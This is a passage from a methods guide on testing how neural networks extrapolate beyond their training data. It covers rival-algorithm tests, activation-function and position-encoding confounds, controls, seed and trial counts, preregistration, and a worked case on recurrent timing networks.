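Exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) is about 0 for a rule-based learner. The paper puts the exemplar end of the scale at 1, but a learner that is indifferent after partial exposure still gets half the answers right, so its EvR can't be more than 0.5. An EvR above 0.5 means that the learner favors the distractor.

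The first test of the protocol used points in a plane, where the two features are equally easy to learn. Logistic regression with a straight boundary, which is rule-based by construction, had an EvR of zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to training points, had a high EvR. Neural networks were in between, with higher values for wider networks.

The next test used film reviews, with sentiment (positive or negative) as the label and the presence of the word "film" as the distractor. A small recurrent network got 84% right on the held-out combination after zero-shot training, 30.1% after partial exposure and 19.7% after cue conflict. The feature-level bias was therefore about −0.3 and the EvR was 0.54. Similarity alone can't explain the drop, because 30.1% is well below the 50% expected from indifference. The word was also easier for the network to learn than the sentiment.

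In the final test, image classifiers learned facial attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using six pairs of label and distractor. EvR varied with how easy the features were to learn, but it was positive even for pairs with no feature-level bias. Network size made no difference. One small classifier trained to identify men classified blond men correctly 75.1% of the time when its training data contained no blond people, but only 60.2% when the data included blond women.

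Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between label and distractor, and the networks might have been responding only to that. To check, Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on other mixtures with the same correlation. Most of the drop in accuracy disappeared, so correlation alone does not determine how these networks extrapolate. But if the two labels are equally common, any other mixture with that correlation has to include some examples of the held-out combination. In the face experiment, these examples made up a quarter of one class. The networks may have done better because they had seen the test combination during training.

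### Later uses

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied partial exposure to transformers. A transformer can store examples in its weights during training or read them in its input, called the context, when it answers. Small transformers trained on artificial data were fully rule-based when the examples were in their weights and exemplar-based when the examples were in context. With examples in context, a language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. Small transformers could also become rule-based in context if their training sequences required it, so the difference is not a fixed property of the transformer design.

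*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) again compared how well language models generalised from information given in context and from further training on it, using various kinds of new information. On average, the models generalised better from context.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related design. Each prompt defines made-up word endings, for example -or for "big", -il for "small", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, and the model has to produce the fourth, "big many", for the new word "wug". Combining the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings of the closest example, "big one", gives *wug-or-um*.

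Of 17 language models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the combined one and three were in between. Size does not explain the split, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia preferred the copied answer and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B preferred the combined one. When the researchers deleted single lines from the prompt, removing the closest example made the copied answer less likely, while removing unrelated lines had little effect. This supports the view that the models that preferred the copied answer were copying from that example.

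Researchers can also build and run the rival models. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) fits a rule-based model and an analogical one to a language model's training data, then compares all three on made-up adjectives.

### How far to move

How far a test must extend beyond the training range depends on the usual error in the answers. In the earlier quadratic experiment, the learned rule and the straight line differ by at least five times the participants' usual error only at amounts of 84 or more. The fivefold margin is arbitrary but cautious. Amounts from 71 to 83 are also outside the training range, but they give weaker evidence.

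Testing further from the training data than necessary has a drawback, because a result at one distance may not apply at another. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) examines how often one model setup's advantage over another persists when the data changes. The advantage usually held after a simple change of vocabulary, but was much less likely to hold after a very strong change of subject area.

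Large inputs can also saturate a network's units, so that different inputs produce nearly the same output. A tanh unit outputs 0.291 and 0.380 for inputs of 0.3 and 0.4, but 0.995 and 0.999 for inputs ten times larger. *Never Reset Again* (2024) describes how a recurrent network in this condition loses its capacity to encode new information. Two networks with different algorithms may then fail in the same way. The researcher can check for saturation by comparing the units' activity during the test with their activity during training.

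### When the activation function decides the answer

Far outside the training range, the activation function alone can determine the general shape of a network's output. Consider a network with one input x, one hidden layer and the output

f(x) = c + Σ vᵢ g(wᵢx + bᵢ),

where g is the activation function and the other letters are learned weights. If g is ReLU, unit i switches on or off at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. Beyond the last of these points no unit switches again, so f is exactly a straight line, with a slope equal to the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. If g is tanh, every term in the sum approaches vᵢ or −vᵢ as x grows, and the output levels off at a constant.

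Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that this holds for feedforward networks of any depth, which pass each input once through a series of layers. They also trained networks with 512 hidden units on four functions, including a sine wave and a parabola. Outside the training range, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines and the tanh networks flattened out, whichever function they had learned.

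Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, gives an example from engineering. The ground under a new building settles by

S(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) millimetres

after t years. Kumar trained three networks on 20 measurements from the first two years, changing only the activation function. All three fitted the measurements with a typical error of 2 to 3 mm. For year 10, when the true settlement is 99.3 mm, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, while the tanh network and one with another S-shaped function, the sigmoid, predicted about 60 mm. The true value at the end of year 2 is 63 mm, so those two networks predicted almost no further settlement.

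Far enough outside the training range, any ReLU network's answers follow a straight line and any tanh network's answers level off, whatever the network learned inside the range. A researcher could easily misread these results as evidence that the ReLU network uses the straight-line method from the previous section, or that the tanh network repeats the nearest stored answer. One check is to retrain with a different activation function. If the far answers change and the answers near the training range don't, the far answers probably reflect the activation function.

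*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that feedforward networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. So a ReLU network that correctly continues a straight line is weak evidence that it learned a linear rule, because it would have continued in some straight line whatever rule it had learned.

A different activation function may not solve the problem. Ziyin and colleagues proposed x + sin²(x) for repeating signals, and their networks extrapolated a sine wave well. But *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that networks with this kind of activation consistently failed to extrapolate a wider set of repeating signals.

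### Positions that training never reached

Length tests on transformers have a similar problem. A transformer needs a position encoding to represent where each symbol is in the sequence. In a learned absolute encoding, each position has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. If the longest training sequence has 16 symbols, the numbers for position 17 never affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and training gives them no information about the task.

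In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to copy the second-to-last symbol in sequences of 8 to 16 symbols. With a learned absolute position encoding, accuracy was 100% within the training lengths and about 7% beyond them, where guessing would give 5%. Rescaling the learned position numbers or interpolating between them after training did not help. With a rotary encoding, in which position affects attention only through the distance between two symbols, accuracy fell slowly and was still 83% at length 48.

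The slow decline has a different cause. Attention weights add up to 1, and every extra symbol takes a small share. Singh and colleagues found that the weight on the correct symbol at length L was roughly

1 / (0.82 + 0.022(L − 1)),

which is 0.87 at length 16 and 0.54 at length 48. The correct position still received more weight than any other in every rotary network and at every length they tested. These networks were using the same rule with a weaker signal, so their falling accuracy is not evidence of a different algorithm.

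They also trained a two-layer transformer to copy earlier symbols at every position. With the learned absolute encoding, it stayed accurate at positions it had trained on and dropped to chance at the rest. Its overall accuracy at length 48 was 37%, close to the share of positions covered in training, which was one third. Someone who saw only the average might think the transformer had partly learned the rule.

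Changing to a relative encoding doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers with nine position encodings and three model sizes, and no encoding worked for every task. One task was to find an earlier copy of a symbol and report what followed it. Only 5 of the 27 combinations produced a network that succeeded at every length on this task. A researcher who tried just one combination could easily have concluded that transformers don't learn a general rule for it.

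Researchers can avoid testing on untrained positions in several ways. Singh and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers gave the training symbols random position numbers from a wider range, so that the network also trained on the higher positions. However, this change to the training might change the algorithm the network learns. It is sometimes simpler to keep the test sequences within the trained length and change something else, such as how many of the symbols matter.

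Recurrent networks have no position encoding, but they can still fail on long sequences. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes these failures to internal states that the network never reached in training.

### Controls

The researcher should test at several distances, because the result at a single distance can be misleading, as it was at step 8 for the repeating two-neuron network. Altabaa and colleagues counted a length as solved only if the same network also passed at every shorter test length.

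How performance changes with distance from the training range can indicate why a model fails. A sudden drop at the edge of the range suggests that part of the network is untrained, while a gradual decline suggests a weakening signal or accumulating error. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained recurrent networks to continue a repeating signal from their own previous outputs, and found that the signal's frequency, amplitude and shape could degrade at different rates. Average error might not distinguish a network that keeps the right shape but drifts in time from one whose output fades away, even though the two have learned different things.

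A researcher interested in two parameters, such as delay and amplitude, should extend each one separately before extending both. If a network passes with a long delay and with a large amplitude but fails with the two together, the failure comes from their combination, and neither single test would have revealed it. Kumar warns of a less obvious version, in which every measurement for a new site is within its own training range but the combination is new.

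Interpolation trials show whether the network learned the task. Altabaa and colleagues also trained transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Even with 8-bit strings, the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right. If such a network fails on longer strings, we can't infer anything about how it extrapolates.

Some OOD trials should be ones that the network would pass under every rival model. Failing them suggests that the unfamiliar inputs themselves are causing trouble. Dasgupta and colleagues' zero-shot condition is an example. The network got 84% right there, so the researchers could rule out the idea that the unfamiliar word "film" was enough to confuse it. In the letter experiment in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, the new inputs did cause trouble. A network trained only on the letters A to M responded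 to N, N, N, Q with A, A, C, E, when the correct intermediate result was N, N, Q, N. If a test of some other change had also used those new letters, the failure would have been impossible to interpret.

Every test also needs a baseline for chance success. If guessing gives accuracy b, Altabaa and colleagues convert a measured accuracy a into

(a − b) / (1 − b),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 75% becomes 50% on a yes-or-no task, and about 74% on a task with 20 equally likely answers.

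A model's existing preference between features can be a better baseline than chance. Chan and colleagues tested a large language model that preferred colour to shape even when neither feature was the better predictor, so they measured its rule use against that preference instead of an even split. Researchers can also disagree about the baseline, as they did over CoinRun, a video game covered in a later section.

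### Recording which answer the network gave

Scoring answers only as right or wrong discards the information that separates rival models. In the word-ending test, *wug-or-um* is evidence of copying and neither method predicts *wug-il-um*, but both would count as errors. Chan and colleagues added a third label unrelated to the test item. A network that divided its answers between the two relevant labels and avoided the third was comparing examples, whereas a guessing network would have used all three. They also recorded answers that matched none of the labels.

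Recording a model's answers can also reveal changes that accuracy misses. Yang and colleagues followed the language model OLMo-2-7B through training. After 630 billion tokens (pieces of text), the copied and combined answers were about equally likely, and the requested value influenced the choice more than the closest example did. Accuracy among the four possible combinations did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

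A summary ratio can hide differences between models as much as accuracy can. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined a widely used set of images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The standard score for these images is the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 0.8, the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

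The same benchmark uses only a small set of labels and ignores a network's other answers. With all their usual labels, standard image classifiers identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average. With the restricted set, they identified 20% and 30%. Based on those averages, the share of shape answers rises from 16% to 40%, although the networks and images are the same.

Some images are also poor tests because one cue is hard to see. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network can't reveal a preference between two cues if it can recognise only one of them. The researcher should therefore test each cue alone before putting them in conflict.

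Yang and colleagues' main score has a similar weakness, because it compares only the copied and combined answers. If a model gives the copied answer a probability of 6% and the combined answer 2%, the score is 75% for copying, even though 92% of the probability is on other answers. To address this, they also compared all four combinations and asked the models to write an answer freely. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), which puts shape and colour in conflict, likewise reports the full pattern of choices alongside a simpler bias score.

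### Checklist

Before running the test, the researcher should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Does the type of change match the difference between the rivals?
- Do the rivals' predictions differ by clearly more than the network's usual error?
- Are the inputs free of untrained positions or symbols, and do the units stay out of saturation?
- Would a different activation function or position encoding leave the expected result unchanged?
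- Are there several distances, with each parameter extended alone before any are combined?
- Are there interpolation trials, and OOD trials that every rival should pass?
- Is there a baseline for guessing and for any existing preference between features?
- Will the records show every answer, including those that no rival predicts?

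## How many networks and how many trials

Running more trials on a network measures its behavior more precisely. Researchers train more networks to learn what the training procedure tends to produce. Ten thousand trials can establish that a particular network follows the straight-line rule, but they are little help in predicting how a network trained from another seed will behave.

Whether the number of networks or the number of trials matters more depends on the claim. A developer about to release a model needs many trials of that model to know how it behaves. To support the claim that transformers learn the general rule for some task, researchers need to test many networks, because the claim is about training runs rather than a single model.

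### Trials on one network

Suppose that two rules predict different answers on each of ten trials, and eight of the network's answers match rule A. The obvious estimate is that the network follows A on 80% of such trials. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower end, eight or more matches would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, eight or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This result therefore can't rule out that the network follows A less than half the time.

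A perfect score also leaves room for exceptions. If a network breaks the rule on a share e of trials, the chance of seeing no exceptions in ten independent trials is (1 − e)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So after ten matches out of ten, the network could still be breaking the rule about a quarter of the time.

| Trials | 95% interval if 80% of answers match | Highest exception rate if all answers match (one-sided 95% bound) |
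|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 26% |
| 30 | 61% to 92% | 10% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |

These figures assume independent trials. A trained network usually gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so ten runs of an identical trial count as only one observation. For a deterministic network like this, a rate of 80% means that the network matches the rule on 80% of the inputs in some set, and the only randomness is in which inputs the researcher draws. The researcher has to define that set, draw from it at random, and vary the details that none of the rivals depend on. In the bit-counting example from the previous section, this would mean a new arrangement of 1s and 0s for every trial.

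Repeated trials are useful when the output involves chance, as when a language model samples its words or an agent samples its actions. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to pick up a red ball in a small grid world, then replayed the saved networks three times with new random draws. An agent counted as having learned the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two checks in a row. Replaying the same weights changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 recurrent agents.

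Trials can also be less independent than they look. Researchers often build test sentences from templates, such as "The [person] visited the [person]", and a network that gets one sentence from a template right will probably get the others right too. If every template supplies m trials, and the answers to two trials from the same template have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

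independent ones. With 100 trials from five templates, m is 20. If ρ is 0.5, the trials are worth 100/10.5, or about ten. Writing more sentences from the same five templates barely helps, because a thousand of them would still be worth only about ten. Spreading the 100 trials over 20 templates raises the figure to 33.

### Odds between two rivals

Choosing between two specified rules can take fewer trials than estimating a rate. Suppose each trial has two possible answers, rules A and B predict different ones, and a network following either rule departs from it on 10% of trials. An answer that matches A then has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9. Three independent answers matching A multiply the odds by 9³ = 729. If two answers match A and one matches B, the odds increase only by a factor of 9.

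The odds are 729 to 1 only if the rivals are equally likely at the start and one of them correctly describes the network. The 10% error rate also has to hold under the test conditions, where it may well be higher than in training, and the errors have to be independent. If the three trials share a template, and an error on one means an error on all, they count as a single trial and the odds are 9 to 1.

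The odds can be enormous even when neither rule fits. If 80 of 100 answers match A and 20 match B, then with a 10% error rate the odds in favour of A are 9⁶⁰ to 1. But a network that followed A with that error rate would match it 80 times or fewer in only about one test in 500. Either the error rate is wrong or the network is doing something else, and the next step is to see what the 20 exceptions have in common.

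### One hundred copies of BERT

An early experiment shows how misleading a single network can be. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a leading language model at the time, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

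On new examples from the training distribution, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which the grammar and a crude rule give different answers. The crude rule is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. It gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although the first does not imply the second. On these subject-object swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Every copy scored at least 93% on word-overlap pairs where the crude rule gives the right answer, so the new sentences were not simply too strange for them.

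The copies varied more on some types of sentence than on others. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", no copy got more than 4% right on whether the student stopped the doctor. Any one of the 100 copies would have been enough to show that failure, but not to represent the results for subject-object swaps. A researcher with only one copy could not have told which results would vary between copies.

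Even the best copy at swaps was far from a reliable reader of grammar, since guessing would score 50%. (A later section looks at how groups of these copies differ internally.)

McCoy and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that trained many networks. In one, 100 copies of each of six network types learned from an ambiguous training set. Some types generalised the same way on every run, but in others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and some preferred the other. In another experiment, with 5,000 recurrent networks, most failed to combine functions they had learned separately, but a few succeeded. A researcher who trained only ten of these networks could easily have concluded that the design never learns to do this.

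### When the average describes no network

If ten networks each follow a rule half the time, their average is 50%. The average is also 50% if five of them follow it 95% of the time and the other five follow it 5% of the time, but then no network behaves like the average.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found groups like these in transformers that had learned addition. They trained small transformers of various sizes on lengths up to 35 and tested them at length 40, using hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes, the accuracies fell into a low group and a high group. As the networks got larger, the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common accuracy jumped. A researcher who trained one network of each size might therefore see a sudden gain in ability, even though the chance of a successful run had risen only gradually.

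Scoring an answer as right only when every digit is correct could create such groups artificially. To check, the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer. The networks still formed two groups.

They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The other group scored at or above 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times larger, trained on the same mixture, scored around or above 25% in all 80 runs.

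With few runs, a single failure can greatly lower the average. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Haque and Sadeque, 2026) compared eight ways of training a small language model to pick the right software function for a request. One method averaged 57.1% over three runs. One of those runs scored 0.9% because the model wrote out its reasoning and stopped before naming a function. The other two must have averaged about 85%.

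The median is less sensitive to a single bad run, so it can hide one. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) trained a network to predict how objects move, then tested it on unfamiliar positions and orientations. The network's error grew by a median factor of 24.8 across five seeds, and by a factor of 157 for the worst seed.

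The simplest precaution is to plot every network as a separate point before calculating any average. With many networks, the researcher can also apply Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the losses of the 80 Qwen models and got a p-value below 0.001. With five networks, neither a plot nor a test can reliably show whether there are two groups.

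### How many networks to train

If a share q of training runs produces a second algorithm, the chance that none of N independent runs produces it is (1 − q)^N. With q = 10% and five runs, this chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Getting it below 5% takes 29 runs.

| Share of runs with the second algorithm | Chance that five seeds miss it | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
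| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

By the same one-sided 95% bound, if all five networks follow rule A, up to 45% of runs could still produce something else. If 3 of 20 networks are exceptions, the 95% interval for the share of exceptions is about 3% to 38%. Even a sample of 270 transformers, as in a later case, would include no example of a 1% minority about 7% of the time.

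These calculations assume that the researcher has classified every network correctly and that the runs are independent. Networks can share more than the researcher intends. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights, so their results don't measure the variation that comes from pretraining. They expected the copies to vary even more if each had been pretrained separately.

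When the aim is to estimate an average over training runs, a formula shows how to divide the effort. If N networks get n independent trials each, the variance of the estimated average is

s²/N + w/(N n),

where s is the standard deviation between networks and w is the average variance between trials within a network. For the subject-object swaps, s is 0.17. Taking each network's rate as p, w is the average of p(1 − p), which comes to 0.19 × 0.81 − 0.17², or about 0.125.

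Suppose the researcher can run 500 trials in total. Five networks with 100 trials each give a standard error of 7.8 percentage points, while 50 networks with ten trials each give 2.9 points. Running 10,000 trials on each of the five networks would reduce the error only to 7.6 points, because nearly all of it comes from having so few networks.

But the earlier intervals show that ten trials are too few to classify each network. Training a network usually takes far more compute than testing it. A sensible approach is to give every network enough varied trials to show which rule it follows, if any, and then use any remaining compute to train more networks.

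### What makes networks more or less alike

How many networks a study needs depends on how much they vary, which depends partly on the task and the training settings. Huang and colleagues measured these effects in their 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 for each task in the standard setup. The four tasks were to compare two pulses separated by a delay of 5 to 20 time steps, remember the last signal on each of several channels, produce a wave of a requested frequency, and track a position from speed and direction.

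After testing the networks on trials or delays of twice the trained length, the researchers calculated the spread of the OOD losses,

σ_OOD = √[(1/N) Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)²],

where Lᵢ is the loss of network i on the longer trials and L̄ is the average loss.

| Change in training | Spread of OOD loss | Internal dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | larger | more alike |
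| Wider network | smaller | more alike |
| Penalty for complex connections | smaller | more alike |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding channels. For the pulse task, they also tried longer training delays and a second output that gave the size of the difference between the pulses. All of these changes reduced the spread, possibly because fewer solutions can meet stricter demands.

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. Huang and colleagues controlled it by dividing the network's output by a constant, γ. With a larger γ, training has to change the features more. Increasing γ raised both the average OOD loss and its spread, and they suggest that the networks were overfitting to the trained lengths. In a later blog post, they describe the OOD behaviour of networks with a large γ first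 as consistent and then as diverging, but the paper's results show that it diverges.

Widening an ordinary network tends to weaken feature learning, so the researchers kept γ the same at every width to isolate the effect of size. In a standard setup, where γ isn't held fixed, a wider network may not give more consistent results. The penalties in the last row of the table pushed many connections to zero or limited them to a few main patterns.

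A researcher who wants to see as many different solutions as possible could therefore start with small networks and a simple version of the task. But the spread of the loss does not measure how many algorithms the networks use, because two networks that use the same rule can drift by different amounts over a long trial.

Estimating the spread of the losses also takes many networks. If the losses follow a bell curve, then with 50 networks the true standard deviation is probably between 0.84 and 1.25 times the measured one. With five networks, the range is 0.6 to 2.9 times.

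### Comparing two training procedures

Researchers often want to know whether one design or training method extrapolates better than another. The number of seeds this takes depends on the difference they hope to detect, Δ, and the standard deviation between seeds, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

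seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to the training of language models by reinforcement learning, where σ was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. The standard deviation has to come from independent training runs. Variation between prompts within a single run is a different quantity and can't be used here.

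Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a large σ in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained language models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes by their scores on 1,000 questions. They had spent weeks trying to interpret differences between recipes before they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured between recipes. The usual error bar for a test of that size is ±3.4 points, but it covers only the choice of questions. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect and about 40 to confirm an effect half that size.

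Pairing networks by seed can reduce the number needed. Reveron-Fonseca trained two network designs on the same 30 seeds and tested them on the same maps. Based on the results, a future comparison of final success rates would need 3 pairs to detect a difference of 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents judged to have "learned the task", by the yes-or-no verdict described earlier, would take 93 pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict was noise from the evaluation.

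More seeds can't make up for too few test conditions. Reveron-Fonseca used 64 test maps, and some were harder than others for every agent. It would take 21 pairs to estimate the difference between the designs to within 5 points on those maps. Estimating it as precisely for new maps would take 178 pairs with the same test set, so adding maps would be a better use of effort.

The number of seeds needed depends on the measure, even within one experiment. Ginjala and colleagues calculated how many seeds their speech-recognition study would need to detect a fixed difference in various measures of fairness between groups of speakers. The answers ranged from one to 94. They describe these numbers as rough because they estimated the spread from six runs, and they consider 94 more seeds than anyone will train.

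Showing that two methods extrapolate equally well is harder still. A difference may not be statistically significant simply because there were too few runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend setting a margin in advance, equal to the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The methods count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

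One example compares two ways of training a network to recognise images from outside its training distribution, with two runs of each. The average scores were 0.702 and 0.708 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the margin for calling the methods equivalent was 0.01. The difference was inside the margin, but its confidence interval, from −0.032 to 0.043, extended beyond it in both directions. With that much variation between runs, an experiment of this size would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method. A larger test set would help little, because the choice of images accounted for only about 14% of the variance.

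Researchers can estimate the variation from a small pilot study, but they should allow for error in the estimate. Knopov and Shvai simulated pilots of five runs per method by drawing from a public collection of 1,000 networks that differ only in their seed. About two thirds of the pilots led to a main experiment that was too small.

### Good seeds and second test sets

If a researcher trains several networks and picks the one that did best on the extrapolation test, some of its advantage is probably luck. Suppose ten networks all follow a rule on exactly 50% of trials, and each is tested on its own random set of 100 trials. The highest of the ten scores will be about 58% on average, but the same network will score about 50% on another 100 trials.

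A second test set can separate lasting differences from this kind of luck. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ten to recognise frost in images of Mars, changing only the seed. They measured certified robustness, the share of test images for which software can prove that no pixel change up to a given size alters the network's answer. The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at one size of pixel change had a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

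Le and Cao then split the 100 test images into halves and checked whether the networks that did best on one half also did best on the other. For the digit networks, the correlation was at least 0.966, so the differences between seeds were consistent across images. For the frost networks, it fell as low as 0.311. With only ten networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so 0.311 is compatible with no consistent difference between seeds.

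In an extrapolation test, the researcher can make the same check by splitting the trials into halves that share no templates. If the same networks follow rule A on both halves, they probably do differ in method from the rest. Even if the best seed from the first half also does well on the second, it won't show what the training procedure usually produces.

Comparing two methods on different test sets causes a related problem. Sumit and colleagues at first found that adding descriptions of the software functions to the prompt raised accuracy by 3.78 points, but they had used only one run of each version, and the version with descriptions had its own, smaller test set. When they used the same data split for both and trained three seeds of each, the version with descriptions was 2.70 points worse, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds.

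### Fixing the predictions beforehand

A network is also more likely to match a rule by luck when the researcher tries many test conditions. Suppose a network guesses on a yes-or-no task. In ten trials, it has a 5.5% chance of matching rule A at least eight times. If the researcher tries 20 different conditions with ten trials each, there is about a 68% chance that at least one produces such a match. A report that described only that condition would look like good evidence for rule A.

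A researcher can do this unintentionally by adding trials until the pattern looks clear, dropping a few networks that "didn't train properly" after seeing their OOD answers, or adjusting a rule to cover the exceptions.

The remedy is to write a plan before running any network on the test conditions. The plan lists the rivals and their predicted answers, the conditions, the numbers of networks and trials, and the result that would count against each rival. It also sets the in-distribution score a network must reach to be included. Huang and colleagues' fixed training loss is one such requirement, because it doesn't depend on how a network extrapolates.

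Reveron-Fonseca's study shows how a plan can change a conclusion. Recurrent agents had beaten agents without memory by 25 points, which looked like evidence that they were remembering what they had seen. But they might instead have been using their state to count time steps, which would help because each episode had a time limit and the reward shrank over time. The plan was to compare them with a memory-free network of the same size that received the time step as an input. The result would support the memory explanation only if the recurrent agents led by at least 15 points on 64 new maps, which stayed sealed until the analysis was final.

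The recurrent agents led by 3.3 points. Without the threshold, this statistically significant lead could have been taken as confirming the prediction, but Reveron-Fonseca reported that it did not support it. Partway through the study, he added a network of the same size that did not receive the time step, and labelled that comparison exploratory. Receiving the time step added 26.6 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos set targets before the reinforcement-learning stage of their project, including one for how often the model would follow an instruction to think in English. The rate rose by 9.1 points, which they reported as a real improvement that fell short of the target.

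A researcher with a plan can still follow up a surprise. If the answers suggest a rule that nobody had listed, the researcher can report the rule as exploratory, write down what it predicts for new conditions, and test those predictions on networks trained from new seeds.

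## Worked case: timing and memory in recurrent networks

Timing and memory tasks suit extrapolation tests because a researcher can lengthen an interval and leave the rest of the trial unchanged. After studying a two-neuron network, Turner and colleagues studied three such tasks from neuroscience. They trained 400 recurrent networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each task and stopped training once the mean squared error fell to 0.0001.

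| Task | Inputs | Correct response | Training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed discrimination | Two pulses of different sizes, separated by a delay | A pulse whose sign shows which input was larger | Sizes from 2 to 10, delays of up to 24 steps |
| Interval discrimination | Two pulses of equal size | A pulse whose sign shows which was longer, the wait before the first pulse or the gap between the two | Both intervals from 10 to 30 steps |
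| Interval reproduction | A "Ready" pulse, then a "Set" pulse | A "Go" pulse that follows Set by the same interval as Set followed Ready | Intervals from 20 to 50 steps |

### Two algorithms for reproducing an interval

In the interval reproduction task, the network has to keep time twice, from Ready to Set and then from Set to Go. Turner and colleagues plotted the networks' trajectories, the paths their states follow during a trial, and found that the networks did this in two ways.

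Some networks use a separate trajectory for each period. The Ready cue starts the state along the first trajectory, and the state's position there encodes how much time has passed. The Set cue then moves the state to a point in a different region that is the right number of steps from Go.

Other networks use the same trajectory to Go for both periods. Ready puts the state about 50 steps before Go, since 50 is the longest interval in training. If Set comes after 40 steps, the state is 10 steps before Go, and Set has to move it back to 40 steps before Go. When Set comes after t steps, it has to move the state from 50 − t steps before Go to t steps before Go.

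Both algorithms work for intervals of 20 to 50 steps. If Set comes late, after 80 steps, the state of a network with one shared trajectory still reaches Go about 50 steps after Ready, so the network responds before Set arrives. It responds at the same time if Set never comes. Turner and colleagues observed that one of their example networks responded before a late Set, at a constant time after Ready.

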